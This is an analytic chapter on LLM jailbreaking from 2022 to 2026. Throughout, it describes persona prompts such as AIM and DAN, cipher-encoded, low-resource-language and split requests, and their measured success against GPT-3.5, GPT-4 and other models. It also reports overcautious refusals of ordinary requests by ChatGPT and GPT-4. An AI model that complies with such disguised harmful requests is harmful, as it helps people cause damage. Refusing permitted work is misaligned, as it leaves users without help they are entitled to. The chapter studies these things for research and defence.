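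### GPT-4's launch figures

OpenAI tried to reduce both kinds of error in GPT-4. It rewarded the model for refusing a set of harmful requests and for answering requests it knew to be safe. The rewards came partly from GPT-4 itself, acting as a classifier. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the classifier received an answer and a written set of rules, sometimes with the user's prompt. It could label the answer as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive or rambling refusal, forbidden content or a safe answer. In one example, an early GPT-4 would not suggest where to find cheap cigarettes, while the launch version declined to endorse smoking but mentioned duty-free shops.

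OpenAI also recruited more than 50 outside experts to attack the model, and used their findings to train it to refuse requests about making dangerous chemicals. Further training data came from labellers who had tried to get round the model's intended behaviour. The report credits 14 people under the heading "Refusals", so by March refusals took dedicated work, whereas Leike and Agarwal had described them as an almost effortless by-product in the original ChatGPT.

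According to OpenAI's *GPT-4* (2023), the company spent six months making the model safer and used feedback from ChatGPT users in its training. If those six months ended at the launch, they began around September 2022, so ChatGPT's users could have contributed only to the second half. OpenAI reported these improvements over GPT-3.5:

- GPT-4 was 82% less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content.
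- It followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often on sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice or self-harm.
- It produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on a standard test, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

The 82% figure is a relative reduction. If GPT-3.5 complied with 50 out of 100 forbidden requests, GPT-4 would comply with 9, but if GPT-3.5 complied with 10, GPT-4 would comply with about 2. OpenAI measured the reduction in internal evaluations, and the example it published for this result is a direct question about making a bomb. The figure is therefore evidence that GPT-4 refused forbidden requests more often, but it is a poor guide to how well GPT-4 resisted jailbreaks.

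OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 System Card*, a document on the model's risks, that data from earlier models' use had helped to reduce the range of jailbreaks that worked, and that it had added new classifiers to its monitoring. This is good evidence that OpenAI deliberately trained GPT-4 against jailbreaks, and unlike the account of adversarial training in ChatGPT, it refers to a model with a known date. OpenAI did not quantify the reduction.

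Two outside checks supported the direction of the claim. Albert, in *Report #4*, took the 82% figure to refer to adversarial prompts and found that only a small minority of the jailbreaks he had collected still worked well on GPT-4. Liu and colleagues also found GPT-4 more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but by much less than 82%.

OpenAI acknowledged that its changes made bad behaviour harder to produce "but doing so is still possible", and printed an example of a jailbreak that used an adversarial system message. System messages carry a developer's hidden instructions, so attackers could use the same channel that OpenAI could use for patches. OpenAI explained that fine-tuning changes behaviour while the original model's ability to generate harmful content "remain[s] latent", as the reweighting formula implies. It therefore recommended monitoring for abuse and a process for improving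 models quickly, alongside the training.

### The same questions in March and June 2023

For the following three months there is a proper before-and-after test. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, used the API to compare fixed versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that OpenAI had saved in March and June. They wrote 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly and judged the replies by hand. They then asked the questions again inside AIM, a popular persona prompt that casts the chatbot as an amoral adviser. These are the shares that received a direct answer:

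| Model and version | Plain question | With the persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 21% | 78% |
| GPT-4, June | 5% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 2% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 8% | 96% |

Chance can't explain GPT-4's drop from 78% to 31%. OpenAI may have trained the June version on this prompt, which was the top-rated one in a large public collection, or it may have made the model refuse more in general. GPT-4 also answered fewer plain questions, which supports the second explanation. Testing a jailbreak that OpenAI had never seen would have helped to show which was right. GPT-3.5's change with the prompt, from 100 questions answered to 96, is too small to mean much.

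In March, GPT-3.5 answered only 2 of the 100 plain questions, fewer than GPT-4, but it answered all 100 with the persona prompt. A model's refusal rate on plain questions can therefore reveal little about whether it will refuse the same questions with a persona prompt. GPT-3.5's lower count on the plain questions also seems to conflict with OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to forbidden requests. Both results can be right, because OpenAI used other questions and counted violations of its policies, whereas Chen and colleagues counted direct answers to sensitive questions. But an outsider relying on the plain questions alone would have concluded that GPT-4 was the less cautious model.

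The study also offers some evidence of a drawback to refusing more. The share of multiple-choice opinion poll questions that GPT-4 answered fell from 97.6% in March to 22.1% in June. Some of this drop may have been intentional, since OpenAI's February guidelines told reviewers to avoid taking a position on controversial topics. In March, GPT-4 often gave a paragraph of reasons when it refused a sensitive question, but in June it tended just to apologize and decline.

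GPT-4 also became worse at following some instructions. When the researchers told it not to apologize or mention being an AI model while answering sensitive questions, it followed the instruction 74% of the time in March and 19% in June. They treated this as a loss of ability to follow instructions, which makes sense for programmers whose software depends on exact wording. But the instruction resembles the ban on refusal wording that Wei and colleagues used as an attack, so a model that doesn't follow it is probably harder to jailbreak. The study doesn't show whether OpenAI made this change deliberately.

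### Criticisms of the study

Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse, mostly because of the mathematics and programming results. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology objected that a change in behaviour is not the same as a loss of capability. The first version of the paper had tested whether the models could identify primes using 500 numbers that were all prime. The newsletter tried 500 numbers that weren't, and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". It concluded that neither version was actually checking whether the numbers were prime.

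Chen and colleagues later added 500 non-primes, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The choice of numbers partly explains why this result seems to contradict the newsletter's. The newsletter had chosen numbers with no factor below 30, while the researchers drew theirs at random, so many had an obvious factor such as 2 or 5. The March model could recognize those easy cases.

The newsletter was clearly right about the programming test. The first version checked only whether code would run exactly as the model returned it, and the June models had begun to put formatting marks around their code. Once the researchers removed the extra text, GPT-4's success rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. Zou himself told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general. Harvard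 Data Science Review published the study in 2024 (Price, 2024, *Journal Article*).

These objections don't weaken the jailbreak test much, because refusing is a behaviour and the critics agreed that behaviour had changed. But the test is limited because it used only one jailbreak. It also started in March, so it can't show what happened to DAN in the winter.

### What users could only infer

*ChatLog* (2023) also tried to follow ChatGPT's changes from outside OpenAI, recording its answers to 21 sets of benchmark questions, some monthly and some daily. The paper assumed that OpenAI might change the model for many reasons, including its budget, engineering constraints and legal pressure, and deliberately did not try to work out which. A change made to save money could also have accidentally stopped a jailbreak from working.

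Rumman Chowdhury, who had helped introduce rewards for finding bias in algorithms, told Fortune (2023) in May that the repair of chatbots was "kind of a scattershot approach". She said that people found a problem, it spread on Twitter, and the company might then fix it if it was bad enough or if the person complaining was influential. Her account fits what is known of DAN, though she was describing chatbots in general.

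Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse and thought people were noticing more of its flaws as the novelty wore off. He suggested that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story". OpenAI did have release notes for ChatGPT, but they were too vague for anyone to check a claim about a particular prompt against them. CERT/CC, which publishes notices about security flaws, later announced that OpenAI had mitigated a ChatGPT jailbreak that a named researcher had reported. No comparable public notice seems to exist for any version of DAN.

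## Encoded, translated and split requests

DAN and most other early jailbreaks left the forbidden question in plain English and changed the text around it. A second group keeps the question's meaning but changes its form, so it no longer resembles the requests in the model's refusal training. Encoding replaces the letters of a request with other symbols. Translation puts the request into a language that makes up little of the model's training text. Splitting divides the request into parts that each look harmless. All three exploit what Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalization.

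For such an attack to work, the model has to understand the altered request and then not refuse it. The share of attempts that produce a harmful answer is therefore roughly

share understood × share of understood requests that the model doesn't refuse

Four studies from 2023 measured attacks that encode, translate or split a request to avoid a refusal. They differ in how well they separate useful answers from nonsense replies, which aren't refusals but give the attacker nothing.

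### Requests written like programs

Kang, Li and colleagues (2023) observed in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs* that a model trained to follow instructions can do some of what a computer program does, such as storing a piece of text under a name, joining pieces together and carrying out steps in order. They then adapted three attacks from computer security: disguising sensitive words, splitting up the request, and building a fictional scenario around it. The fictional scenarios were much like those used in ChatGPT's first week.

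The researchers wrote 25 scenarios, five each for hate speech, conspiracy theories, phishing, other scams and fake product endorsements. They counted an attack as successful if it triggered neither OpenAI's filter on requests nor its filter on answers, and the model gave a usable reply. Disguising words and framing the request as fiction each succeeded in all 25 scenarios, and splitting the request succeeded in 24.

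But the plain requests had already succeeded in 13 of them, including every non-phishing scam and every fake endorsement. An attack could help only in the other 12, where splitting worked 11 times. The researchers needed fewer than ten attempts to write each prompt and presumably kept the wording that worked, so their figures show that a bypass was easy to find, but not how often a given wording would succeed.

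Human raters also scored scam e-mails from several models on a five-point scale, with 50 opening e-mails per model. ChatGPT averaged 4.42 for convincingness, text-davinci-003 averaged 4.31, and the original GPT-3 averaged 1.66. The older model was therefore of little use to a fraudster even when it didn't refuse. The test included no e-mails by real fraudsters and no real targets, so the ratings only compare the models with one another.

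Kang and colleagues estimated that a model could write an e-mail for between $0.0064 and $0.016, against about $0.10 for a person. The lower figure uses the price of text-davinci-003, $0.02 per 1,000 tokens, which implies an e-mail of about 320 tokens. The higher figure uses an outside estimate that ChatGPT cost $0.0003 per token. At that rate, 320 tokens would cost $0.096, so unless ChatGPT's e-mails were much shorter, the higher figure should be about six times higher, and the saving almost disappears. The human figure is also rough, because it combines the lowest call-centre wage in a 2007 report, adjusted for inflation, with the length of a typical call. The lower figure still supports the claim that the text was cheap, because text-davinci-003 was nearly as convincing as ChatGPT in the first test. None of these figures includes the work of finding a bypass or dealing with victims.

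The researchers told OpenAI about the attacks on 3 January 2023, and the company replied six days later that it was aware of the issues. By the time the researchers published in February, many of their exact prompts had stopped working, but modified versions still worked. They didn't report how many prompts fell into either group. Their account is still better evidence of a patch than anything published about DAN, because they had kept the prompts and knew when OpenAI had received the report.

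They also argued that a theorem from computer science limits any filter that reads only the request, because no method can predict what every possible program will do without running it. That theorem doesn't rule out a filter that catches most of the requests people actually send. Filtering the answer is also easier, because the model has put the pieces together by then, but the attacks in this experiment usually got past that filter too.

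### Ciphers

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, tested encoded requests on the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They took 199 requests from each of 11 subjects in a Chinese safety benchmark and used them in both Chinese and English. Each prompt also told the model that it was an expert in the cipher and included three sample exchanges with harmful answers. GPT-4 judged whether the answers were unsafe, and its judgments matched human ones about 96% of the time on the subject of crime. People also checked whether 50 answers for each cipher were natural and relevant, which the table below calls "readable".

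These are the results for requests about crime in English. The unsafe rates are shares of all answers, including unreadable ones.

| Form of the request | GPT-3.5, readable | GPT-3.5, unsafe | GPT-4, readable | GPT-4, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| ASCII, a computer code for letters | 48% | 37% | 100% | 68% |
| Caesar cipher | 0% | not measured | 94% | 73% |
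| Morse code | 0% | not measured | 86% | 55% |
| Plain English, with instructions that mention a cipher | 100% | 38% | 96% | 71% |

GPT-4 was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 to all three ciphers because it understood more of the requests. In ASCII, dividing the unsafe rate by the readable rate suggests that about 78% of GPT-3.5's readable answers were unsafe, against 68% of GPT-4's. The samples are too small for that difference to mean much, but they give no sign that GPT-4 was less likely to refuse requests it understood.

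The last row complicates the paper's conclusion about ciphers. The request in that test was in ordinary English, yet GPT-4 gave unsafe answers 71% of the time, so the instructions and the harmful examples must have caused much of the unsafe behavior. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the harmful examples with harmless ones, that rate fell to 1%. The rate for ASCII fell to 2%, but it was still 26% for the Caesar cipher and 40% for Morse code. These lower rates are a better measure of the effect of the encoding itself.

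The researchers also tried ciphers they had invented, which couldn't have appeared in the models' training text. These failed even with more than ten examples. Anthropic's Claude 2 gave readable answers to 96% of the ASCII requests and unsafe answers to none of them. A disguised request can only get past a model's refusals if the model can read it, but a model that can read it won't necessarily comply.

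### Languages with little training text

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used no instructions, role or examples. They took 520 harmful requests in English from a public benchmark, ran them through Google Translate into 12 languages, and translated the replies of GPT-4's June version back. People then sorted each reply as harmful, a refusal or unclear. Here are the four languages with the least training data, together with Bengali and English:

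| Language | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% |
| Bengali | 13% | 81% | 6% |
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% |

In Hmong, GPT-4 refused only one request in twenty, but it gave a harmful answer to fewer than a third. Many of the unclear replies translated the request or named its language. In other cases the model misread the request, such as by taking "script" to mean a stage play instead of a computer program. The harmful answers were less detailed than those GPT-4 gave in English with the AIM persona prompt.

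The paper's best-known figure, 79%, counts a request as a success if it worked in any of the first four languages. That figure is relevant to an attacker who can try all four, but no single language came close to it. If success in each language were independent of success in the others, the separate rates would combine to about 84%. The actual figure is close to that, so failure in one language did little to predict failure in another.

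Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, had native speakers translate 315 harmful requests into nine languages. They called a language low-resource if it made up less than 0.1% of a large archive of web text. GPT-4 judged the replies after machine translation back into English, and in a pilot its judgements had agreed closely with human ones. For plain requests, the unsafe rates of the June models were:

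| Languages | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Arabic, Korean, Thai | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Bengali, Swahili, Javanese | 14.9% | 10.2% |

GPT-4's 10.2% is compatible with the 79% in the other study because the two papers tested different sets of languages with little training text, and the higher figure combines four of them. In Bengali, which both papers tested, GPT-4's rates were almost the same, at 12.7% and 13.3%.

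Deng and colleagues treated these results mainly as a risk to ordinary users, such as Bengali speakers who ask questions in their own language without attempting a jailbreak. To simulate deliberate attacks, they added the AIM prompt in English. This raised the average unsafe rate across the nine languages to 81% for GPT-3.5 and 41% for GPT-4, and the amount of training text in each language made little further difference. When the researchers translated AIM as well, GPT-3.5's rate dropped to 59%, with the largest falls in the low-resource languages. They suspected that the model no longer fully understood the instructions.

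As a remedy, they trained GPT-3.5 on 500 further examples in the ten languages, which reduced its rate of unsafe answers to plain requests from 10.2% to 4.0%. Its accuracy on general tests tended to fall as the share of safety examples rose. When requests included the AIM prompt, the retrained model still gave unsafe answers 60% of the time.

### When a more able model is more exposed

The cipher results fit the idea that more capable models are more exposed to such requests, as do Wei and colleagues' results for Base64, where GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5. Most of the translation results don't fit it. In Deng and colleagues' test, GPT-4 was safer than GPT-3.5 in seven of the nine languages. The exceptions were Chinese, where GPT-4 gave 11 unsafe answers and GPT-3.5 gave 7, and Javanese, where they gave 36 and 27. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

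GPT-3.5 could already understand these languages fairly well. Only 2.9% of its answers were irrelevant or incoherent, compared with 2.6% of GPT-4's, so GPT-4's greater ability added little new risk, and its better refusal training reduced the unsafe rate. GPT-3.5 could not produce readable answers with Morse code or the Caesar cipher, so only GPT-4 could be misled. Greater ability therefore makes a model more vulnerable mainly when it lets the model read a form of request that it couldn't read before. After that, the model's vulnerability depends on whether its refusal training covers that form.

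The other two studies can test this only indirectly, because Kang and colleagues did not include GPT-4 and Yong and colleagues tested only GPT-4. But in GPT-4, Hmong and Guarani produced the most unclear replies and also fewer harmful answers than Zulu. Among open models, Llama 2's chat version had an unsafe rate of only 2.8% across Deng and colleagues' nine languages, but 22% of its answers were unusable, rising to 41% in Bengali. Its unsafe rate was probably low partly because it could not answer well in those languages.

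A developer can also close a gap without removing the ability. Yong and colleagues found that Base64 worked on only 0.2% of their requests to GPT-4's June version, and suggested that OpenAI had added protection against it. Wei and colleagues found a rate of 34% for the March version, but they used different requests, so the two rates aren't exactly comparable. Yuan and colleagues got unsafe answers from the same June version with other encodings, so any such protection was narrow.

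### Multilingual tests since 2025

Models from some developers no longer follow the 2023 pattern, in which English was safest and low-resource languages were least safe. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) reran the 315 requests in all ten languages on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They tested 61 configurations, mostly the same models at different randomness settings, and sent each request ten times. GPT-5.2 scored the answers, and its judgments of whether an answer was safe matched those of two human evaluators at least 93% of the time.

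Unsafe rates ranged from 2.3% for one Claude configuration to 28.1% for one of xAI's Grok models. OpenAI's models scored between 4.2% and 6.6%. GPT-4 averaged about 5.5% over the same ten languages in 2023, so there is little sign of progress at OpenAI on these requests. But the scoring rules differed, and the OpenAI models that scored 4.2% and 6.6% were both small "mini" versions. The study came out in May 2026, before that summer's flagship models.

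In 22 of the 61 configurations, the model was less safe in English than in the low-resource languages. For Grok, the unsafe rate averaged 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok had failed to understand the other languages, and found signs of this in only 2.2% of cases. But the 22 configurations include all 16 from Grok and all four from DeepSeek, so they represent far fewer separate models. OpenAI's models often still did worst in Swahili or Javanese. Being safer in low-resource languages than in English is also little improvement when the difference comes from a high failure rate in English.

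The requests may make the gap look smaller than it is. They have been public since 2023, so developers could have trained on them, and they don't include Zulu, Hmong or the other languages in which GPT-4 had done worst. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes that most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. It adds that developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and then only in a few widely used ones.

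Research suggests that the gap persists in open models. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that models refuse fewer harmful requests in languages with less data, while still answering harmless ones. Yet the models' internal states distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in these languages. The researchers took a refusal signal from languages with plenty of data and added it to the internal state of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, which restored refusals in the other languages. The model seems to have detected the harm without acting on it, much as Zhao and colleagues found with other jailbreaks.

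Safety is still difficult to measure in the languages with the least data. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that tests of free-form answers often fail to distinguish safety from basic failures of grammar, which is also why Llama 2 looked safe in Bengali. Claims that refusal works the same way in every language also rest on narrow samples. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) points out that an earlier study that reached this conclusion covered 14 languages, of which only Yoruba was truly low-resource.

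## The people and websites that shared jailbreaks

A jailbreak written in ordinary language is easy to share because anyone can paste it into a chat without understanding why it works. In the winter of 2022–23, people shared jailbreaks on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack, and on a few websites that collected prompts.

Far fewer people wrote new jailbreaks than shared them. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023. They started with those who posted most about breaking language models and asked each for more names. The group included professors, software engineers, an artist, a professional penetration tester and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. The participants had no agreed name for their hobby, and only two called it jailbreaking. One participant thought the active group on Twitter was "maybe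 at most like a dozen people".

That guess leaves out Reddit, where many users were anonymous and the researchers' method was less likely to reach them. But it fits what the participants said about how they worked. Someone posted an odd result in a group chat, and others adapted it or used it to devise another. Most kept no orderly record of their prompts or the model's answers, so much of what they learned existed only in scattered screenshots. Some participants therefore collected and annotated other people's examples. Even a professional team that Inie and colleagues interviewed started over when it turned to language models, at first copying what people on Twitter were doing.

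### Jailbreak Chat and the prompt libraries

The best-known collection was Jailbreak Chat, which Alex Albert opened in early 2023 while studying computer science at the University of Washington. Metz reported that Albert filled it with prompts from Reddit and other forums, along with his own. In February he started a newsletter, which he said had several thousand followers by April. The site lasted until 2024.

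*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes how the site worked. Anyone could submit a prompt, which went online after a brief check. Logged-in users could vote it up if it worked or down if it didn't, and could change their vote later. The site ranked prompts by upvotes minus downvotes. Most were general-purpose jailbreaks with a space at the end for the user's question. Researchers also used the site, and Liu and colleagues took the 78 prompts in their study from it, including the four versions of DAN.

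FlowGPT and AIPRM were broader libraries that included jailbreaks among prompts for other purposes. Piet and colleagues checked 2,674 supposed jailbreaks that another research group had gathered from FlowGPT, AIPRM, Reddit and Discord. They set aside 1,036, all from FlowGPT, because these were single-purpose role-play scenarios, often long stories meant to produce explicit content. Only about 900 of the full set were general-purpose jailbreaks. Many users of these libraries apparently wanted explicit fiction more than a way to get any question answered.

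### How copying and voting selected prompts

When people copy a prompt, alter it and post the result, others copy the versions that seem to work, and the rest disappear. This can improve a prompt even if nobody knows which parts matter. It can also preserve sentences that do nothing, because people copy them along with everything else. The points game in DAN 5.0 may have been an example.

Voting improved on this because many people tried each prompt, not just its author. In a hypothetical example, one prompt works 29% of the time and another 97%, roughly the rates Liu and colleagues found for DAN 5.0 and DAN 7.0 on restricted subjects. If 20 people try each prompt once and vote honestly, the first gets a net score of about −8 and the second about +19.

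But people may leave without voting when a prompt fails. Suppose only one in five of those people votes, and the weaker prompt is famous enough to attract 200 people while the better one still gets 20. The weaker prompt now ranks higher, with a score of about +30 to the better one's +19 or so. Its higher rank then brings it more visitors.

Vote totals also mixed old results with new ones. If a prompt had 500 upvotes when OpenAI patched it, and 100 users then voted it down, it would still have a score of 400. Earlier voters could change their votes but had little reason to come back. A vote also didn't show which model the person had used, what they had asked, how many times they had tried or whether the answer was correct.

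### Detectors that must keep up with new jailbreaks

Piet and colleagues used the changing votes to estimate which jailbreaks people used at different times in 2023. They collected 188 archived copies of Jailbreak Chat's data from late February to late December. After removing prompts that needed several messages or had no place to insert a question, they had 76 left. They assumed half of the users were novices, who chose prompts in proportion to each prompt's total votes, and half were experienced users, who chose in proportion to how fast the votes were rising. They drew ten prompts for each day, which produced 3,000 simulated uses.

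In this simulation, one prompt after another became popular and was then replaced by the next. The researchers added the roughly 900 jailbreaks from the other sites and 19,650 ordinary messages from real chatbot conversations, then trained a detector to tell the two apart. A detector trained only on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

Retraining largely solved this problem. Each week, the detector labelled the new messages itself, and the researchers retrained it as though those labels were correct. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary messages, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, as many as when it learned from human labels. Without retraining, it caught 95.8%. However, when the detector began with only one week of human-labelled data, retraining on its own labels gave no clear improvement.

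The researchers concluded that general-purpose jailbreaks changed slowly enough for a detector to keep up, but their data probably exaggerates this. They drew 3,000 times from 76 prompts, using each about 40 times on average, so the detector often received prompts it had already processed, with a new question attached. They also filled the gaps between archived copies by assuming that votes changed steadily. Real users may have switched prompts more abruptly, and attackers who knew about the detector could have written prompts to evade it.

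The detector did much worse on two kinds of computer-generated attack that were absent from its training data. It caught only 10% and 14% of those that had produced harmful answers. Piet and colleagues therefore tried a second method, which starts with a message that has already drawn a harmful answer. Software replaces the forbidden question with ten others and checks whether the message gets harmful answers to those too. This caught 51% and 79% of the same successful attacks, but it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary messages, which would mean 10,000 false alarms a day for a service that handles a million ordinary messages daily.

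### Curiosity, play and the complaint about paternalism

Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed broke models for fun in their own time. One started by wondering whether the model would do something and got absorbed for an hour or two. Another asked for a fight between two fictional characters, got a scene in which they discussed their feelings and hugged, and liked it better. Albert told Metz that getting past a refusal was like unlocking the next level of a video game. Some interviewees also wanted attention or work. One had written a tweet that about 100,000 people saw, and another hoped to be hired to break models.

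Others were worried about safety. One wanted to stop Altman, and anyone who trusted him, from believing that OpenAI had its AI under control. None of the 28 said they wanted to do harm, though the researchers acknowledged that people were unlikely to tell them about anything illegal.

Some jailbreakers objected to the refusals themselves, although Inie and colleagues do not list protest as a motive. Walker, who wrote the first DAN prompt, thought some restrictions blocked harmless content, and DAN 6.0's author wanted to expose political bias. One interviewee argued that if a private chatbot says something rude and "you're the only person who sees it, who cares, right?" Another thought it did not matter whether a model said racist things, because people would be racist or not regardless. Others disliked the style of the answers. One called them "anodyne" and "waffly", and another said the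 model had an "incurable LinkedIn brain condition".

OpenAI conceded part of this complaint in February 2023, admitting that ChatGPT refused some requests it shouldn't have. Mark Riedl, a Georgia Tech professor, told Metz that he had needed a jailbreak to get a prediction for a basketball tournament. The privacy argument is weaker when an answer could help someone hurt a third person. The interviewee who made it worried about that too, and said that a bot insulting people in public was a different matter. The political complaint is harder to assess, because testing it would require comparing refusals of matching requests from different political sides.

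People can also object to OpenAI's choice of rules and still care whether it can enforce them. The interviewee who dismissed the racist answers thought it important to know whether a developer can stop its AI from doing something when it tries.

### Why a crowd finds what a test team misses

Suppose a weakness is so obscure that each person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it, independently of everyone else. The chance that at least one of n people finds it is

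1 − (1 − 0.00001)^n

If each person has a one in 100,000 chance of finding a particular weakness, the chance that at least one of 50 testers finds it is about 0.05%. With a million users, the chance is over 99.99%. About ten of those users can expect to find the weakness, and once one of them posts it, everyone else can use it.

Skill only partly makes up for having few testers. If each of the 50 testers were 100 times as likely as an ordinary user to find the weakness, their combined chance would be about 5%. Persistence helps more: if each tester made 1,000 separate attempts, each with an ordinary user's odds of success, the team would have a 39% chance.

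Users' attempts are not independent, because people copy each other. A thousand users who paste in the same DAN prompt are mostly testing one idea, although the model's randomness makes each trial slightly different. If a million users try only 10,000 different ideas, their chance of finding the weakness drops from near certainty to about 10%. The chance would be just as low if only 10,000 of the million were trying to break the model.

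Everyone is also attacking the same model. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the weakness exists, and if it does, each person has a 1 in 50,000 chance of finding it. Each person's overall chance is still 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one of the million users finds it is only about 50%, because no number of users can find a weakness that doesn't exist.

Copying can also help when people improve on each other's near misses. One interviewee compared the process to improvised theatre, with the group repeatedly reworking the same idea. So the crowd's true chance could be higher or lower than the simple formula gives. But even 10% is about 190 times the testers' chance, and a model may have many weaknesses. If it had 100 of this kind, the crowd would find about ten on average, while the 50 testers would probably find none.

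### Contests and bounties

An OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models, but users who kept sending prompts that broke its policies could be warned, suspended or banned. Brockman reposted one of Albert's jailbreak posts and wrote that "democratized red teaming" was one reason OpenAI released its models. He also said the company was considering a bounty programme that would pay people for reporting weaknesses.

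A bounty gives people a reason to report a jailbreak privately, so that the company can fix it before others use it. On a public site, people earn votes and followers by posting prompts that many others can use immediately. Public posting still helps defenders, because developers and researchers can read the prompts too. Inie and colleagues noted that many of the techniques they recorded had stopped working, partly because people had shared them so openly. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* also describes prominent jailbreakers' collections as a resource for developers.

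Jailbreaking also takes place in organized contests, which set a target and choose a winner. HackAPrompt, which large AI companies helped to fund, had ten levels with different obstacles, such as filters on what entrants could type. Entrants nearly always had to make a model write one fixed phrase. A fixed phrase makes success easy to check, but Inie and colleagues wondered whether it also influenced the methods people used. Getting a model to write a harmless phrase is weak evidence that it would give dangerous instructions.

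Το Βήμα's *Ποιοι είναι οι AI jailbreakers* (2026), a Greek newspaper article drawing on a Guardian interview, reports that 30,000 people tried HackAPrompt within a year. It dates the contest to about 2024, but researchers published a study of it in 2023, so the figure may refer to a later edition. The winner, Valen Tagliabue, spent much of 2025 working with Anthropic to test Claude. According to LiFO's *«Βλέπω ό,τι χειρότερο έχει γεννήσει η ανθρωπότητα»*, he specializes in emotional manipulation and reports his discoveries to the developers. He was euphoric after one success, but the next day he was crying on his terrace. He attributed this to spending hours manipulating something that talked back.

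Researchers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) commonly said they began studying attacks on language models because they had seen users get past safeguards and share the conversations online.

### The communities in 2026

Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, its largest jailbreaking group, in December 2025. The group had over 229,000 users, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). WIRED's *Google’s and OpenAI’s Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* (2025) found that some members were also using the group to ask for sexualized images of women made without their consent. One user posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini, and someone did. The Star (2025) reported that Reddit removed the request and the image after WIRED drew attention to them.

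A Reddit spokesperson told WIRED that the site prohibits such images, but Reddit officially based the ban on a rule against breaking the site. Some users guessed that Reddit was protecting its data deals with AI companies. It is therefore unclear whether Reddit objected to jailbreaking itself or to what some members used it for.

PiunikaWeb reported that X (formerly Twitter) had changed its terms to prohibit jailbreaking and prompt injection from 15 January 2026, and that users who broke the rule could lose their accounts. The site suggested that the major platforms were acting together, but the timing alone is weak evidence of that.

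After the Reddit ban, many users moved to Discord. In May 2026, Το Βήμα described a group of nearly 9,000 jailbreakers run by David McCarthy, a 34-year-old in San Jose, who called his interest a constant obsession. LiFO reports much the same motives as in 2022: safety work, curiosity, annoyance with companies' filters and, for some, darker aims.

In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, Ryan Aliapoulios of Open Measures, which monitors threats on online platforms, said that people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord, sell them on Telegram and advertise on X. He admitted that his view of X was partly subjective, and his research was about cybercrime, so it may not describe hobbyists well. If jailbreakers do more of their work on Discord, developers and researchers will find it harder to follow than when anyone could read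 the prompts and votes on Albert's site.

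## How researchers measured jailbreak success

Votes on a site like Albert's showed which jailbreaks people liked, but not how often they worked. Researchers measure that with the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a jailbreak gets an answer judged to break the rules. Two careful teams can get very different rates for the same jailbreak, because the rate depends on which questions they ask, how they judge the answers, how many tries they allow and which version of the model they test.

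A jailbreak's reported success rate depends on how researchers count repeated attempts. If a jailbreak works 5% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. One team might count every attempt and report 5%, while another might count a question as a success if any of ten attempts works and report about 40%.

If a jailbreak always works on one question in 20 and never on the others, its average success rate is 5%, and trying each question ten times doesn't increase the number of questions it works on.

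### A survey of 15,140 prompts

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt websites or in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They classed 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly by the tags users had given them. They then grouped the jailbreaks by how many small edits it would take to turn one into another. This produced 131 clusters of prompts, which they call communities. About 91% of the clusters contained fewer than nine prompts.

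The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 632 of which shared only one each. Another 28 accounts kept sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most active account posted 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days.

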